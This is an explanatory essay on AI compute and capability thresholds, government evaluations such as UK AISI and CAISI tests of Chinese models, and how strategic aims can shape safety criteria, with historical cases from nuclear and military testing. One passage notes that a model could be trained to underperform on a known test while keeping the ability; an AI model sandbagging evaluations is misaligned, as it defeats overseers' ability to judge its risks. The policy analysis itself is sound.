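# How AI safety thresholds, evaluations and standards come to carry national strategic aims

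## What AI safety thresholds, evaluations and standards are

Governments and AI companies use technical rules, or safety criteria, to decide which AI systems are dangerous and which are acceptable. A criterion may be a limit on the computing used to train a model, a described ability that calls for extra protection, a test, or a published standard. The states that write or rely on these criteria also compete with one another over AI, which raises the questions of whether that competition shapes the criteria and how outsiders could tell.

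The choice of tests can greatly change how far ahead one country's AI models appear to be. In a May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, part of which is secret, it was about eight months behind. Both results can be reported honestly, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model can do well on one set and poorly on another. CAISI states that it committed to its suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. Someone still has to choose the tests, and that choice can affect policy, since a two-month lead suggests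 rather different policies from an eight-month lead.

### Compute thresholds

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes a large body of data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which legal duties or controls apply.

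Legislatures and governments set these limits. The European Union's AI Act sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it.

Developers can estimate their total from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Or they can work from the model itself. For an ordinary large language model the usual estimate, which the European Commission (2025) includes in its guidelines for developers, is:

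C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works backwards through the model to correct it.

Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

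C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is above the European threshold and well below the old American one. With half the parameters and the same data, it would come to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold. But the Commission accepts any good-faith estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so the smaller model could be reported as below the threshold even if its true total were above it, at up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

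Counting compute also involves choices. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. But a developer who trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. Two models of similar ability can therefore have very different official totals.

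A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer may contest this, and the European Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out the duty to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a model off the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

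Compute thresholds count operations rather than measure harm, mostly because counting operations is practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that a regulator can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The article treats compute as a filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. It acknowledges that small models specialising in biology or chemistry can be dangerous with very little compute, and it cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability roughly every nine months. If that rate holds, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP will take about 10²⁴ two and a half years later, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ will miss models that have it.

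### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as materially helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer must have extra safeguards in place when a model has that ability. Safeguards are measures that stop the model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output.

The companies have written most of these thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three early examples: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The policies covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Broadly, under each policy the company tests a model for the relevant ability and goes ahead with development or release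 if the model falls short of the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must add the matching safeguards before going ahead, and if it cannot, it should hold the model back.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set some kind of threshold for severe risks. These thresholds are mostly promises, because each company sets its own, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides what to do. It can also change the thresholds. European law adds some outside scrutiny, since companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice submit their safety frameworks to the AI Office.

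Older industries often set a limit on risk itself. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues would like AI companies to define similar limits, but they concede that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on such limits. They advise companies to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The criteria in use are therefore proxies for risk. Capability is a rough proxy, and compute is a rougher one because it is itself a proxy for capability.

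### Evaluations

A capability threshold is useless without a way to tell whether a model has reached it, and evaluations provide one. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Companies evaluate their own models. Universities, foundations and government institutes also write tests, and CAISI's suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro drew on all of these sources.

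The two government bodies that matter most here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and CAISI also had "Safety" in its name until that year. NIST has since renamed CAISI again, and the center's page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though its mid-2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and other Chinese models came out under the name CAISI.

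The two institutes sometimes work together. In July 2026 they tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test that used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so completing the attack shows little more than an ability to attack small, weakly defended systems.

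The institutes also looked at safeguards, and found that Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on public sale have them on. Kimi K3 was a weaker attacker than the American models but has fewer restraints than their public versions, and there is no formula for combining ability and safeguards to determine which model is more dangerous.

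Open-weight models complicate safeguard tests further. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models did, but it also found signs that the model was harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI cautioned that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. A good score therefore indicates much less protection than it would for a model that stays on its maker's servers.

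The consequences of a bad evaluation result depend on whose rules apply. A bad result may delay a release under a company's own policy, or lead to an order from the Commission in the EU. American testing is largely voluntary. NIST has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI evaluates their models before release. In August 2026 the White House settled the details of further voluntary tests, which cover the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official who announced this did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. A month later, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the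 published framework, outsiders cannot check its criteria for strategic slant or anything else.

### Written standards

A written standard is an agreed document that sets out how to do something, such as manage the quality of an AI product or run a test. The other criteria apply to a model, but a standard often applies to the organisation behind it, which is assessed on whether it follows the agreed procedure. Most standards are voluntary, so a company that ignores one faces no direct penalty, though it may lose customers who insist on it. Standards gain real force when a law refers to them.

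The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in which national standards bodies take part and vote. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In China, the national committee TC260 drafts cybersecurity standards, including security requirements for generative AI services that cover training data and how reliably a model must refuse forbidden questions. NIST publishes guidance for the United States and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system.

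The EU ties standards to law unusually closely. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the AI Act. Whoever drafts the standard therefore decides much of what the law requires in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline with updates to October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which is partly why the EU postponed some of its rules. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

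For general-purpose models, which include large language models, the Commission had not even requested standards by then. It relies instead on the voluntary code of practice. Following the code does not bring the same legal presumption, but the Commission warns that companies that do not follow it may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Strategic aims and bent criteria

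A strategic aim is a state's goal of gaining or keeping an advantage over other states, as distinct from reducing harm. Sometimes a government states this aim openly. NIST gives CAISI the task of evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI's listed duties also include assessing "the state of international SI competition" (SI stands for super intelligence), guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. That CAISI has both safety and strategic duties does not imply that any particular test it runs is skewed. Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one, though each needs different evidence.

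In a hypothetical case, a country's largest AI developer trains its models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its foreign competitors use 2 × 10²⁵. The country adopts a compute threshold of 10²⁵.

This threshold has strategic effects, whatever the legislators intended, because the foreign firms must do the paperwork and the home firm need not. Anyone with a list of models and their training compute can confirm this. But the claim is weak, because nearly any threshold will burden some countries more than others, given that their developers differ in size and methods.

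Now suppose the minutes of a ministry meeting show that officials liked 10²⁵ partly because it spared the home firm. The country then chose its criterion partly for strategic reasons. This is a claim about motives, so it needs support from documents, testimony or stated missions. The motive may not have affected the number, however, if the ministry's engineers had already arrived at 10²⁵ by studying what models of various sizes can do.

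A criterion is bent if competitive advantage explains its content and it would have been different had it been chosen only to reduce harm. In the invented country, the threshold would be bent if the engineers had recommended 5 × 10²⁴ and the ministry had doubled the figure so that the rule would not cover the home firm. A criterion can also be bent to be needlessly strict on foreign firms. Any kind of criterion can be bent. An institute might choose tests on which a rival's models do badly, or a company might raise a capability threshold because a foreign competitor has just released something similar.

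The definition is hard to apply because it compares a criterion with one that nobody wrote, and "reducing harm alone" does not determine a single number. Koessler and colleagues list the judgements that go into an acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of precautions, and how to handle uncertainty. Reasonable people with no interest in national advantage would still set the threshold in different places. It is therefore hard to show that a criterion within that range serves a strategic aim. A criterion well outside it is suspicious, but rivalry is only one possible explanation.

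Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the European threshold of 10²⁵ reflected the technology of 2023, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Somebody choosing a threshold in 2026 purely to reduce harm might well choose a different number. But slow procedure and a wish for legal predictability would explain the delay at least as well as any strategic aim, and being out of date does not by itself mean that a threshold has been distorted to serve one.

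## The view that thresholds are instruments for measuring risk

People who design thresholds usually describe the work as a measurement problem. They want to regulate danger, which nobody can measure well, so they choose something measurable that tends to rise with it. On this view, a threshold that burdens one country's developers more than another's does so because of the models those developers build, and a threshold that is out of date only needs recalibrating.

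*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this case at length for compute. Heim and Koessler wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that also produced the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. More training compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so they treat compute as "a very crude proxy" for risk and do not claim that it measures risk. They defend using it because a regulator must first decide which models to examine at all, and they think the alternatives are worse for making that decision.

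### The case for compute

The link between compute and loss is the most regular. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. The link between loss and capability is less regular, partly because many tasks require every step to be right. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that a model that gets each step right with probability q completes a chain of r steps with probability q^r.

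As a model steadily becomes more reliable at each step of a long task, it can go from nearly always failing the task to usually completing it. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. If we assume for simplicity that the steps are independent and one error ends the attack, a model that is 90% reliable at each step finishes about 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 seems to have improved in a similar way. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, smaller versions scored close to zero, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP.

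Such jumps in ability are a reason to doubt forecasts based on compute, since total compute does not show which ability will appear or when. They also give a regulator a reason to look closely at any unusually large model, and total compute is enough to identify such models.

Developers know roughly how much compute training will use before it starts, so a compute threshold can also trigger precautions needed during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Capability tests can be run only once there is a model to test.

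Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can confirm roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking a capability claim requires access to the model and often rerunning the tests. Compute is also harder to game. With the same methods, training with less compute produces a weaker model, but a developer trying to stay under a capability threshold might train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability.

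A high threshold exempts small developers because training runs that large cost too much for them. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶, using an optimistic price and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. A fixed threshold will gradually stop exempting small developers, because the compute that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

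All this supports a fairly modest use of compute. Heim and Koessler compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms once they reach 45 million monthly users. A platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that number. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger relatively cheap duties, such as notifying the regulator and running tests, and that the test results should determine which expensive safeguards a model needs.

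### Ways round the number

Sara Hooker, who headed the research arm of the language model developer Cohere in 2024, thinks this is still too generous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better algorithms, distillation and compute used at run time can all make a model more capable than its training compute would lead one to expect.

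The evidence on algorithms partly supports each side. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation across all the models. Even two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

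They also tracked the least compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score of 15% after correcting for guessing. It fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If it had halved every nine months, it would have fallen only sixfold.

Compute is therefore a good way to identify the most capable models of the moment, but a poor way to identify every model that has reached a given ability. It is still a reasonable guide for a regulator worried that the largest models will do something nobody has seen before. But if the regulator is worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a known toxin, a fixed compute threshold will miss more and more of the models that have it.

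Defenders of compute thresholds have a partial answer. Heim and Koessler expect the erosion to be gradual, which would give regulators time to lower the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that large developers usually reach a new ability first, so watching them gives society time to prepare before the ability spreads. This partly applies to distillation too, since somebody has to train the stronger model before anyone can copy its outputs. But early warning does not give regulators control over the smaller models that follow.

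Run-time compute is a harder problem. A model can spend more computation on a question by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts, and none of this appears in its training total. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in run-time compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute would then perform like one trained with:

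10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

That is above both the European threshold and the old American one, though the model's official total is a tenth of the European figure. Running a model on that scale is too expensive for ordinary use, but someone with one important task might pay for it. When Ord wrote, the main limit was that many methods stopped improving well before a 10,000-fold increase, though he noted that developers were quickly finding methods that kept improving.

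Heim and Koessler expected smaller gains from improvements made after the main training run than Ord's example shows. They estimated that the improvements of 2024 were equivalent to using up to 5 to 20 times the training compute, and suggested that regulators could allow a margin of about tenfold for future ones. They also doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. Ord's example is equivalent to a more than 600-fold increase in training compute, so a tenfold margin now looks small.

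Adding run-time compute to the total would be awkward, because whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how someone used it. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. He admits this would make the rule more complicated and the cutoff less clear. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to run-time compute.

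More recent data show that training compute is failing as a proxy more on some tasks than on others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated a ceiling for each level of training compute, defined as the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and checked whether later models exceeded it. The ceiling barely moved between periods on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in maths. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard competition problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

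Developers may have achieved some of that gain by training small models on more data, which increases compute without adding parameters. Still, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the European threshold.

None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous ability, so using the results to predict dangerous abilities takes some guesswork. Hacking is a lot like maths in that it takes many steps and the attacker can check whether each one worked. Ord expects run-time compute to help most with tasks of this kind. For work that depends more on specialist knowledge, as some biology does, the results may be closer to those on MMLU-Pro. If so, a single compute threshold will go out of date faster for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

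The two camps sound further apart on policy than they are. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Heim and Koessler also want updates and additional criteria. The two camps differ mainly on whether a fixed number is worth having in the meantime. The case for one is weaker than it was in 2024, but it is still useful as an initial filter, provided nobody assumes that a model below the threshold is safe.

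### From risk to capability

Whoever sets a capability threshold has to decide how much ability is too much. Koessler and colleagues would base that decision on a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year. They would then use a risk model to trace how an AI system could lead to that harm, and work backward to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

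Here is an invented case. A regulator decides that a new model may add at most five expected deaths a year from attacks with a certain toxin. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, that 1% succeed, and that a successful attack kills 50 people on average. Half of the groups would use the model. If it raises their chance of success by p, the added risk is:

10 groups × p × 50 deaths = 5 deaths, so p = 0.01

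The model may therefore raise the success rate from 1% to 2%. Nobody can test that directly. But suppose the main obstacle is a difficult laboratory stage, which 10% of novices complete unaided, and a tenth of those go on to succeed. A 2% success rate then corresponds to 20% of novices completing the stage. Evaluators can test this with a harmless substitute for the toxin, and the 20% completion rate becomes the capability threshold.

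Safeguards also change the result of the calculation. If they stop nine of the ten groups from getting help, even a model that took every novice through the laboratory stage would add only 4.5 expected deaths, and the developer could release it. But if an attack would kill 500 people instead of 50, the threshold without safeguards drops from 20% of novices to 11%, and the estimate of deaths could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

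The limit on risk is also a choice. Koessler and colleagues report that, across industries and countries, the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They add that deciding which harms a threshold should cover involves economic and geopolitical considerations as well as safety.

A well-chosen capability threshold can still fail if the tests miss the capability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing as a search for the most dangerous thing a system can do. The result is a lower bound, since the system may be able to do worse things that the tests missed. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level of danger, the chance of underestimating the danger by at least d is e^(−kd). With k = 2 and d = 1, in arbitrary units, that chance is about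 14%. Halving the sensitivity raises it to about 37%.

Bova and colleagues argue that competition between AI companies can leave testing short of resources or stop people from acting on the results. Rivalry could therefore do damage even if the written threshold were exactly what a cautious regulator wanted, because models would cross it unnoticed. The argument is theoretical and includes no data on real tests.

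### What the view predicts

If thresholds are measuring instruments, they should change when knowledge of the hazard changes. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving a compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given ability then takes less compute. Evidence that models of a certain size are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so are better defences against attack. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a given amount of compute, but they do not change the danger of a model trained with it. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare those developers is therefore accepting more risk to reduce paperwork.

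If this view is right, thresholds may move in either direction, but the changes will follow test results, incidents or new measurements of algorithmic progress, and the officials or companies that make the changes will be able to point to the evidence. A foreign rival catching up is not, by itself, evidence of this kind.

One awkward case for this view is a threshold that automatically follows the largest model in existence, an option Heim and Koessler discuss. It would rise whenever anyone, including a foreign rival, trained a larger model, even if nobody had learned anything new about the danger. The justification would be that the largest models are the least understood, but that only works if somebody has studied the models that drop below the threshold and found them reasonably safe.

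A rival's progress can also change the hazard itself. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the risk a model adds to what already exists, but they say it is unclear whether that baseline should include competitors' systems. In the invented case, suppose a rival releases an open-weight model that already gets 20% of novices through the laboratory stage. A second model of equal ability would then add very little risk, and its developer could argue for dropping the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

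A rival catching up can therefore be an honest reason to relax a criterion, but only if the rival's model has the specific ability in question and the people who might misuse that ability can get access to the model. The rival's nationality should make no difference, so an equally accessible model from a domestic competitor should justify relaxing the criterion by just as much.

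## The view that technical design is a form of politics

Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make technical knowledge and artefacts, argue that a threshold can measure danger fairly well and still serve a national aim. Somebody has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold and which cases to leave out. Several options are usually scientifically defensible, and each helps some groups more than others. The people choosing often know this, and sometimes they pick an option because of whom it helps.

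### Two French reactors

The historian Gabrielle Hecht uses the word "technopolitics" for designing or using technology to pursue political goals. She developed the idea in her 1998 book on the French nuclear programme, *The Radiance of France*. *Political Designs* (Hecht, 2019) compares two reactors of the 1950s. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, was in charge of G2, and the nationalised electricity company, EDF, was in charge of EDF1. Both reactors ran on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide to cool the core. But the CEA's leaders wanted plutonium that could go into a French bomb, while EDF wanted cheap electricity.

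These aims called for different reactors. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it eventually becomes plutonium-239, the kind used in bombs. If the fuel stays in the reactor too long, heavier kinds of plutonium build up, which can split spontaneously and make a bomb explode unpredictably. CEA engineers calculated that no fuel should stay in for more than 250 days. For electricity, though, fuel should stay in until it has produced as much heat as possible.

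G2 held up to 28 pieces of fuel in each of 1,200 channels, so replacing them all every 250 days meant changing about 134 a day. The CEA could not keep stopping the reactor for that, so it demanded a machine that could load fuel while the reactor was running. The contractor built one and encased it in 56 tons of metal and concrete. The CEA also wanted G2 at full power all the time. The electricity grid could not always absorb that much power, so EDF's engineers had to add a device to take up the excess heat.

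For EDF1, EDF's engineers chose a loading system that worked only when the reactor was stopped. It was simpler and cheaper, and it limited how much weapons-grade plutonium the CEA could demand. They also raised the gas pressure from 15 bars to 25 and put the heat exchangers right beside the core, which made the reactor more efficient.

No French government had decided to build a bomb when the CEA designed G2. In 1954 the head of government, Pierre Mendès-France, asked which part of the nuclear research was only of military interest. Officials told him that nobody could separate the military work from the civilian work for another three years, and he let the research go on. The order for a bomb came in April 1958, when G2 was almost finished, and France exploded its first in February 1960.

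The political strategy depended on the reactors working. Without plutonium from the CEA's reactors, France could not have tested a bomb on schedule. Because G2 also produced some electricity (25 megawatts at most), the CEA could present it as a prototype power station. In 1957 a French engineering journal told its readers to judge the spending by its "development potential" and not by the power of the installations. Hecht thinks the reactors were among the strongest arguments for a bomb, though she does not say they made one inevitable.

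Something similar is probably true of safety criteria. A compute threshold with no relation to danger would persuade few people, so it would be a poor strategic tool. Evidence that a threshold tracks danger therefore does not rule out a strategic aim behind it.

Hecht's evidence is stronger for the designs than for some of the motives. The fuel times and pressures come from technical documents. But she relies on one engineer for the suggestion that some CEA committee members preferred graphite to heavy water partly to keep out Communist scientists, whose experience was with heavy water. The official reasons, that France already made graphite and that a heavy-water plant would be expensive, could explain the choice on their own.

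### From machines to measurements

The American political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two ways in which artefacts have politics. In the first, a designer chooses a feature that favours or excludes some people, although a different feature would have worked. In the second, a technology requires, or at least strongly favours, a certain kind of social organisation, whoever designs it. Winner's example of the second is nuclear power. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) reports his argument that a society cannot choose nuclear plants and also preserve democratic social forms.

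Setting a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ is a choice of design feature. Secret tests are a little more like Winner's nuclear plants, because they work only if some institution can keep the questions secret and outsiders trust that institution. This gives the institution some authority, whatever the questions are.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour remarked that science is politics by other means. A laboratory result that people rely on can change their behavior as effectively as a law can. The difference in means matters, because a minister cannot make a result hold up in the next experiment by announcing it. *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off* (Fino, 2017) quotes a stronger claim by Latour and his co-author Steve Woolgar, that scientific activity is "a fierce fight to construct reality". One can doubt that claim and still accept that people bargain over measurements.

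The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found such bargaining in the history of nuclear missile accuracy, even though accuracy is a physical measure of how close a warhead lands to its target. pbvinge's online summary of MacKenzie's book *Inventing Accuracy* lists laboratories, firms, armed services, strategic doctrines and test practices among the things that produced accuracy. MacKenzie argued against explaining it as natural technical progress or simply as a response to governments' demands for better weapons. Experts also disagreed about how well test results predicted accuracy in a war, because American crews fired test missiles from California towards the Marshall Islands, whereas in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic.

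MacKenzie did not think a grand plan lay behind all this. In a passage that Beauman (2020) reproduces, he compares nuclear politics to the politics of any office, which outsiders find "intricate, devious, and boring". If he is right, strategic aims will often enter safety criteria through dull committee work, and someone looking for a master plan will miss them.

### What a test has to resemble

In *Put to the Test*, Stark and Marres define a test as an "orchestrated attempt to reveal an entity's potentially unknown properties or capacities". They also describe tests as instruments of government and political intervention. Trevor Pinch, another sociologist of technology, explained that tests leave so much room for argument because testers observe only the test. To conclude anything about a war or an accident, they have to judge that the test resembles it in the ways that matter. Two sides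 can agree on every reading and still disagree about the resemblance, and repeating the test will not resolve that disagreement.

An American missile defence interceptor has to hit a warhead travelling at about 7 kilometres per second and tell it from any decoys. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, counts two successes in six flight tests between 1983 and 1992, then one in three attempts in 1999 and 2000. The Pentagon's director of testing told Congress that in the later series the interceptor could easily distinguish the warhead from the other objects because their infrared signatures were so different. Critics concluded that the programme was avoiding realistic decoys because the interceptor could not handle them. The general in charge replied that the tests were mainly meant to show that an interceptor could hit a warhead at all, which is an ordinary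 way to develop a difficult technology.

The Bush administration decided in 2002 to deploy the system anyway, partly on the argument that deployment would allow more realistic testing. Spinardi found that the tests instead became less demanding after several failures, because the programme now needed public successes. The political commitment had changed what counted as a successful test, without anyone having to falsify a result.

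Fino, a US Air Force officer, describes open bargaining over two trials in 1977. The Air Force and Navy were testing missiles and tactics with their new fighters, the F-15 and F-14, and both services knew that the results would affect what they could buy. Computers decided whether each simulated missile had destroyed its target, so the organisers needed an estimate of how vulnerable each aircraft was. Each service insisted that its own fighter was harder to destroy. The organisers could not settle the matter, so they used a model based on the F-4E for both, although the new fighters were supposed to replace it.

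The test range was only 30 miles across, so the organisers required pilots to identify targets by sight before firing. The Navy then fitted its aircraft with a television sight so its crews could see further. The Air Force protested that this upset a carefully negotiated balance, but its protest failed. The second trial alone took 3,222 flights, and officials afterwards disagreed about whether it supported buying more fighters or better ones.

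AI evaluators face the same difficulty. Anyone applying the Kimi K3 cyberattack results to a real company has to decide how much it matters that the simulated network had no active defenders.

### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Hecht's later work concerns how dangers are classified. *An elemental force* (Hecht, 2012), a summary of research for her book *Being Nuclear*, uses the word "nuclearity" for how places, objects and hazards come to count as nuclear. In 1957, when governments were setting up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), South Africa wanted a permanent seat on its board and feared that opposition to apartheid would prevent it. It won the seat because of its uranium production. By the late 1960s it had other nuclear facilities and wanted to sell uranium freely, so it and other producers lobbied for uranium production to no longer be classed as nuclear. The agency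 left mines and ore-processing plants out of its list of principal nuclear facilities in 1968, and in 1972 it excluded ore from the material subject to safeguards.

Producers could now sell yellowcake, the powder that mills make from uranium ore, without the agency's inspections, although the uranium was as radioactive as before. Niger sold about 300 tons to Iraq in 1981, and it also sold to Libya and Pakistan.

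Niger and France had earlier used uranium's safety classification to bargain over its price. In 1974, Niger's president argued that uranium was special and that France should pay a price that reflected its nuclear importance. The French negotiators cited the IAEA's definitions and replied that it was an ordinary commodity.

A numerical limit can work in the same way. At a French-run uranium mine in Gabon, radiation exposures rose in late 1968. Better ventilation was expensive, and the new director, whom Hecht describes as more attuned to budgets, noticed that international labour guidelines were less restrictive than the French rules when applied to his mine. He recalculated the limit and in effect tripled the permitted exposure, and he could cite a respectable international source for his number. In December 1969, 56 workers were over the limit, but by March 1970 none were over the new one.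 He was saving money rather than pursuing a national strategy, but a government could use the same method.

Hecht says that radiation is physical and exists however people detect or classify it, but that its presence alone does not decide whether a mine counts as a nuclear workplace. Macfarlane (2012), in *Nuclear impacts*, puts this less carefully, taking her to show that being nuclear is a social construct and not a function of the thing itself. Hecht can criticise the change in the limit because the miners' exposure was real under either one.

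### Six points of entry

These cases suggest six points at which an aim can enter a safety criterion. The AI examples show where a choice exists, but none of them is evidence that anyone made that choice for strategic reasons.

| Point of entry | Earlier case | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity measured | Defenders of G2 preferred "development potential" to power output | The EU threshold counts training compute and leaves out run-time compute |
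| The cut-off | The mine director in Gabon tripled the exposure limit | A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP spares a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁴ |
| The comparison system | Organisers gave two new fighters the vulnerability of an old one | An institute can compare a foreign model with the best domestic model or with one of similar price |
| The exemptions | The IAEA left out uranium mines and ore | EU developers who use distillation need not count the stronger model's training compute |
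| The label | South Africa won a board seat because its uranium counted as nuclear | The EU's "systemic risk" label brings extra duties for a model's developer |
| The choice to publish | The Gabon mine did not tell a worker his radiation readings | The White House agreed a framework for testing models and had not published it a month later |

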